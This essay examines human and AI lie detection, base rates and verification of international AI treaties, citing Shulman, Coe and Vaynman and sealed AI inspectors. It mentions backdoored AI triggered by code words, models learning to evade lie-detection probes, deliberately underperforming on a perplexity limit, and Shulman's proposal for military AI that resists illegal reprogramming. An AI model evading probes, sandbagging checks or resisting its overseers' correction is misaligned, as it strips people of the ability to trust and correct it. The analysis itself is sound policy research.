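Governments have their own reasons to pay for this research. Shulman's example is a US military that depends on a contractor's AI, which the contractor could turn against the government with a code word. He thinks a backdoor in a Boeing aircraft would be much less useful to a saboteur, because an aircraft can't take over the state.

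### Lie detection in people

Without help, people are poor judges of lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 judges. On average, the judges classified 54 per cent of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, because people tend to assume that others are honest.

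The polygraph records signs such as breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. After reviewing the evidence, the US National Research Council concluded in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) that tests about a specific incident, such as a theft, do much better than chance but fall well short of perfection, at least with people who haven't trained to beat them. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees for unknown offences.

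Newer systems use AI to look for patterns in what people write. Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, trained a model on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. It did well on the kinds of statement it was trained on, but was close to chance on a kind it hadn't seen.

A detector can also change how its users behave. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) built a system that judged 67 per cent of written statements correctly, while people judged about half correctly. People without the system were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. When offered the system, only about a third of people asked for its judgement. Those who asked were more willing to act when it labelled a statement a lie than people who received its judgement without asking.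 A tool that is wrong a third of the time can therefore make people readier to accuse others, including innocent people.

The bigger obstacle to screening is the base rate, the share of the tested group who are guilty. The National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. The first two rows of this table use its figures, and the last row shows how accurate a test would have to be for 90 per cent of the people it flags to be guilty.

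| Test | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | About 1,600 | 0.5 per cent |
| Set to spare most innocent people | 2 | About 40 | 5 per cent |
| Accurate enough to trust an accusation | 8 | About 1 | 90 per cent |

The first test wrongly flags 16 per cent of the 9,990 innocent employees, or about 1,600 people. To match the last row while still catching eight spies, it could flag only 0.9 innocent people on average, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 11,000.

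Repeating the test would help if the results were independent, but they probably aren't, because someone who sweats when a stranger questions their loyalty is likely to sweat every time. If they were independent, and only people who failed three times counted as suspects, about 41 innocent people and five spies would remain.

The same test is much more useful when lying is common. If half of the 10,000 employees were lying, about 83 per cent of the people it flagged would be liars.

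Base rates affect AI lie detection too. Suppose a model gives a million answers and 100 of them are lies. A probe that catches 96 per cent of lies and flags 1 per cent of honest answers would find 96 lies and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Developers can easily examine a suspicious answer or run the model again, whereas a false accusation can end a person's career.

### Could much better AI change these figures?

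A far better AI could question someone for hours and compare each answer with messages, travel records and bank accounts, instead of relying on sweat or word choice. It might notice contradictions that no human interviewer would have time to find. This could greatly reduce false alarms, since a truthful person's nervousness wouldn't change their bank records. But much of the improvement would come from ordinary investigation, and a private intention may leave no record.

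It would also be hard to prove that such a system was accurate enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1 in 11,000, researchers would need to test about 33,000 people they knew to be honest and get no false alarms. They would also need to test known liars, but volunteers who lie in a laboratory have little to lose. In real cases, the proof of a lie is often a confession, and examiners press hardest for one from people who fail the test. Liars who pass may therefore be missing from the data, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Smith and colleagues describe a similar lack of reliable examples for AI.

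People can also learn to beat a detector. An intelligence service with its own copy could train its officers against it, much as Cundy and Gleave's models learned to get past theirs. Even a perfect lie detector would pass someone who is sincerely wrong. For example, a diplomat could honestly deny a weapons programme that their government had hidden from its own embassy.

Rulers who screen their subordinates may not care much about false alarms. In the spy example, a leader who dismissed everyone who failed the first test would lose about 1,600 loyal employees. Two spies would remain among nearly 8,400 people, so the proportion would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200. A court couldn't fairly convict anyone on that evidence, but a dictator choosing generals might think the test worth using.

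Shulman's example of a party that scores its members for loyalty shows why a regime might want such a tool. He told 80,000 Hours that soldiers and officials help protect democracy because they can refuse to join a coup, and he worries about AI taking their place. A test for disloyalty could weaken that protection even before AI replaces them, by letting a leader remove the people most likely to refuse.

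## Could verification make possible the deals that rivals now refuse?

Inspectors can count missiles or computer chips without knowing whether a president is sincere, so a state can sometimes make a useful treaty with leaders it considers liars. Even so, most states arm without any agreed limits, at great expense. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion.

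### Why rivals turn down deals that would help both

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a country called Strongland with an 80 per cent chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. Suppose they both want something worth 100, and a war would do each of them 10 worth of damage. Strongland can expect 70 from fighting and Weakville 10, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90.

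The essay draws on a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon to explain why they might fight anyway. One reason is private information. Strongland has an incentive to exaggerate its strength and resolve, so Weakville can't take its word for either. The other is that a state can't always bind itself to keep a promise. If Strongland expects to have superintelligent AI next year, it can promise to respect today's split, but once it has the AI it could take everything. Weakville may prefer to fight while it still has a 20 per cent chance of winning. The essay treats this second problem as the greater danger in a race for superintelligence.

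The shared estimate of military strength that Bostrom and Shulman hope for would help with the problem of private information. But it wouldn't make Strongland's promise more binding, and an accurate forecast might confirm Weakville's fears.

Verification can help with promises, because it lets Weakville see a violation in time to respond. Coe and Vaynman argue that with enough monitoring, neither side needs to trust the other or know whether its aims are hostile. But monitoring also reveals things unrelated to the treaty. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

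Inspections thorough enough to deter cheating can expose secrets worth more to a state than the treaty. Suppose that, compared with complying, a state gains 4 by cheating undetected and loses 6 if caught. If inspectors catch cheating with probability p, the expected gain from cheating is 4(1 − p) − 6p, or 4 − 10p, so cheating is worse than complying once the chance of detection exceeds 40 per cent. But if the treaty saves each state 3 by preventing an arms race, and inspections that thorough would expose secrets worth 5, even a state that intended to comply would refuse to sign.

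The required detection rate also rises with the gain from undetected cheating. If that gain were 40, as it might be in a race for AI that could disarm a rival, inspectors would need to catch about 87 per cent of cheating.

Coe and Vaynman have a formal model of the same problem. In each period, a state can pay a cost k for a chance λ of acquiring new weapons, and its rival's spies notice the attempt with probability τ. A deal without inspectors can hold only if:

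δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal. G is how much better off a cheater would be with new weapons than if the deal collapsed, and δ is the weight states give to the next period. The left side is the reward a cheater risks losing, since the other side discovers the cheating either when the weapons appear or earlier, through spies. Inspections raise the chance of detection, but they also help the inspecting side fight, which may tempt that side to break the deal.

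Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, though the great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks had reason to object, because states kept refusing inspections thorough enough to deter cheating.

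### Shulman's case for a deal on AI

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that each bloc would probably dislike being militarily helpless more than it would like to dominate the others. If nobody knows who will win the race, they may all prefer a deal. Suppose a bloc values winning at 10, losing at −30 and a deal at 0. With an even chance of winning, it can expect −10 from racing, so it should prefer the deal. A bloc that put its chances above 75 per cent would rather race, so there is reason to negotiate before anyone is that confident.

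Shulman thinks even a short lead could become permanent. Robot-run industry that doubled 12 times in a year would grow to 4,096 times its original size. If the leader used that industry to claim the resources of the oceans and space, rivals could catch up in technology and still have far less to build with.

Smaller countries have some leverage for now. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require, and US export controls depend partly on its help. Shulman thinks the Dutch should ask for treaty assurances while America still needs them, for instance that it won't use AI to seize unclaimed resources. He thinks they should also develop enough expertise to check American models, and have staff in American data centres. Wiblin asked what would stop the US from changing the model later. Shulman answered in part that an AI as capable as a person could report an attempt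 to steal or reprogram it. But the report would be useful only if other countries could still act on it.

Shulman's view of pauses also depends on timing. He didn't sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, although he agreed with a later statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. He told 80,000 Hours that extra months would matter far more once AI was automating AI research, and that an early pause might use up the willingness to stop later. A voluntary pause would also give an advantage to the companies and countries least worried about the dangers.

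Shulman's first choice is an international deal to control the pace during that late period. Failing that, he would prefer a race between large blocs in which the leader was far enough ahead to spend extra months on safety. He thinks a close race between companies would be worst. He said he might feel differently about a pause if all the great powers backed a binding agreement.

### Checking chips, AI systems and leaders

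Chips are the easiest part of an AI agreement to check, because training the largest models takes huge, power-hungry data centres. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for the US and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. States might not declare all of it, but Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

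Counting chips doesn't show what the AI running on them will do. Verification is hardest early on, before each side can train its own adviser. A country that is behind might have to accept safety rules for future AI in return for a share of the proceeds, without seeing the weights of the leader's system or being able to judge it. Shulman thinks cross-examination by that country's weaker models might partly make up for this on a few critical questions.

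If the leader is willing to share more, Shulman proposes building the system jointly, with inspectors from several states watching what code and training data go into it. If that can't rule out a backdoor, the states could share a simple recipe and each train a copy. No state would then need to trust another's copy, but several governments would have an AI that could help them build weapons of mass destruction.

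Inspecting chips or models does not reveal what leaders intend, and human lie detection is too inaccurate to do so. A treaty can still work if it makes violations visible early. But if one secret violation could decide the contest, states will still worry about each other's intentions.

### Armies that would refuse a coup

Political parties inside a country have a similar problem. Shulman argues that democracies survive partly because the losers of an election expect decent treatment and another chance to win. They would have less reason to expect either if the government commanded an army of machines that obeyed every order.

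He therefore wants military AI to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and to resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. Rival parties would audit it together, and changing its principles would require a large supermajority. The rules would also need to cover disputes over who is in charge. In some Latin American crises, the president and the congress have each claimed lawful authority, and the army has settled the dispute by choosing a side.

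Joint audits should be easier between rival political parties than between enemy states, because an opposition inspector isn't looking for military targets. But every extra inspector could leak military secrets abroad. An AI that resists reprogramming could also be harder to fix if its makers had given it the wrong goals. Shulman wants it to resist only illegal changes, so it would have to tell a lawful correction from a coup, perhaps while judges and generals disagreed.

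### AI inspectors that forget what they see

The inspection trade-off would be much less severe if an inspector could look at everything, report only whether the state was complying, and forget the rest. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose giving this job to an AI model. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customer data safely, but the company wants to keep its code secret. The regulator and the company agree on a model, an exact question and the permitted answers. The model reads the code in a sealed environment and can answer only YES or NO, and the system keeps no memory of what it read.

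In the treaty example above, an inspector that cut the value of the exposed secrets from 5 to 1 would turn a loss of 2 into a gain of 2. But the treaty would have to limit the number of questions, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a million.

Shumailov and colleagues tried a simple checking task on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, and it was right only 35 per cent of the time. They noticed that it succeeded more often at writing a program to do the check, and today's models are far more capable. A more lasting difficulty is that nobody can prove a model has correctly answered a loosely worded question, such as whether a laboratory's work is "defensive".

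Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built what they describe as the first working version. Their model runs in a protected part of a processor that the computer's owner can't read. The other party sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with a digital fingerprint of the program. This shows that the agreed program is running now and that nobody is replaying an old result. Duddu and He found that a model could still leak secrets in its answers, so they trained it to resist leaking them and added a monitor that rewords suspicious answers.

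The system was tested on documents and databases, not on anything like a rival's AI programme. It requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and China might well reject an inspector that relied on an American company's signature. The system also doesn't cover attacks that work out secrets from signs such as a chip's timing or power use.

Other proposals depend more on people and special hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers.

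| Proposal | Main cost | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart: inspectors visit data centres | Rivals see inside sensitive sites | Possible with enough political will | Visits may reveal too much |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*: six layers of checks | Research and new devices | Many tools still need building or testing | Nobody knows how well the layers would resist a determined state |
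| Plan A: open research and monitored data centres | Under $10 billion at first, then 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre | Engineers still need to develop the devices | Undeclared chips, and companies' reluctance to publish their research |
| Shumailov and colleagues: a sealed AI inspector | Running the model | A design that current hardware only partly supports | No proof that its answers are correct |
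| Duddu and He: a working sealed model | A loss of less than 6 percentage points on other tasks | Prototype | Trust in the chipmaker |

The cost of verification looks trivial next to what companies spend on AI. States would find it harder to accept the intrusion and to have the tools ready in time.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police confiscated hospital records. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik described the programme to British intelligence after defecting in 1989, and President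 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Shulman mentioned the programme to Patel only in passing, but it is a good test of his hopes for verification. Counting equipment wouldn't have shown what it was for, because a fermenter can produce vaccines or anthrax. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem that states want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. AI data centres also have both civilian and military uses, though they are much easier to find than a laboratory growing bacteria.

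A sealed AI inspector could have read Soviet laboratory records without revealing legitimate secrets, but the Soviet government could have withheld the incriminating ones. AI might have done more good outside the country, by piecing together purchases, scientific publications, satellite images and reports of unexplained deaths. This intelligence work wouldn't have needed Soviet consent.

The United States publicly raised suspicions about the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1980, but the Soviet bioweapons programme continued for about another decade. In 2001 the US rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they wouldn't catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. A trustworthy AI inspector might address the worry about secrets, but it couldn't inspect a site that nobody had declared.

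### Agreeing on what to measure

Even with perfect inspectors, a treaty has to limit something worth measuring. Suppose governments agreed to limit how capable AI could become, and used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limit. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score means better predictions.

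Predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable, so this limit would be easy to game. A company could stop improving its model's text prediction just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, to make it a better hacker. Or it could train the model to do slightly worse on the test text while keeping its other skills. Inspectors would correctly report that the company had complied, even though the danger the limit was meant to control kept growing.

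Limits on computing power have a related weakness, because a state could obey a cap on chips and still improve its models with better software. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that such software improvements had recently let language and image-recognition models reach similar performance with a hundredth of the computation. Negotiators could combine several measures and revise them often, but each revision would give a reluctant state another chance to hold out.

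### What happens when someone cheats

Detection deters cheating only if getting caught has bad consequences. If a state in the earlier example still gained 4 from undetected cheating but lost nothing when caught, it would expect to gain from cheating unless detection were certain. Shulman accepts that a ban on powerful weapons needs a system that stops any attempt to break it.

Plan A proposes making progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, states would destroy the data centres they had built since signing, so that nobody could race faster than before. This would reduce the reward for cheating, but only if states did it. Each would have a reason to wait for the others to go first, and a state already ahead might refuse.

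Intentions can also change while everyone is complying. Shulman told Patel that governments might cooperate while the risk of an AI takeover looked high, then treat a 1 per cent risk as zero and start racing. He hoped repeated dealings would help, because each side could see whether the other kept its word and respond if it didn't. That works best when a betrayed state can still retaliate, and a state that lost an AI race might not be able to.

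Inspectors may be working for someone else. Iraq feared that weapons inspectors would pass information to its enemies, and an AI inspector could have a backdoor. Each side could supply its own AI inspector and let both examine the same material in a sealed system. If the two inspectors disagreed, people would have to investigate, so a dishonest state could still use false accusations to gain access.

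The pace of AI may be the hardest problem for diplomats. Shulman compares very fast growth under fixed election cycles to a British prime minister who took office in 1800 and was still governing today. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, as American and Soviet officials were during the Second World War, rather than a treaty that officials sign and take home. Hostility needn't rule this out. A War on the Rocks review of past agreements found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. Even so, Kokotajlo's team gives anything like Plan A only a 5 to 20 per cent chance.

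Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Shulman warned in 2024 that restraint by one country would give an advantage to those that carried on. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If he is right, the US could begin regulating before the verification tools were ready.
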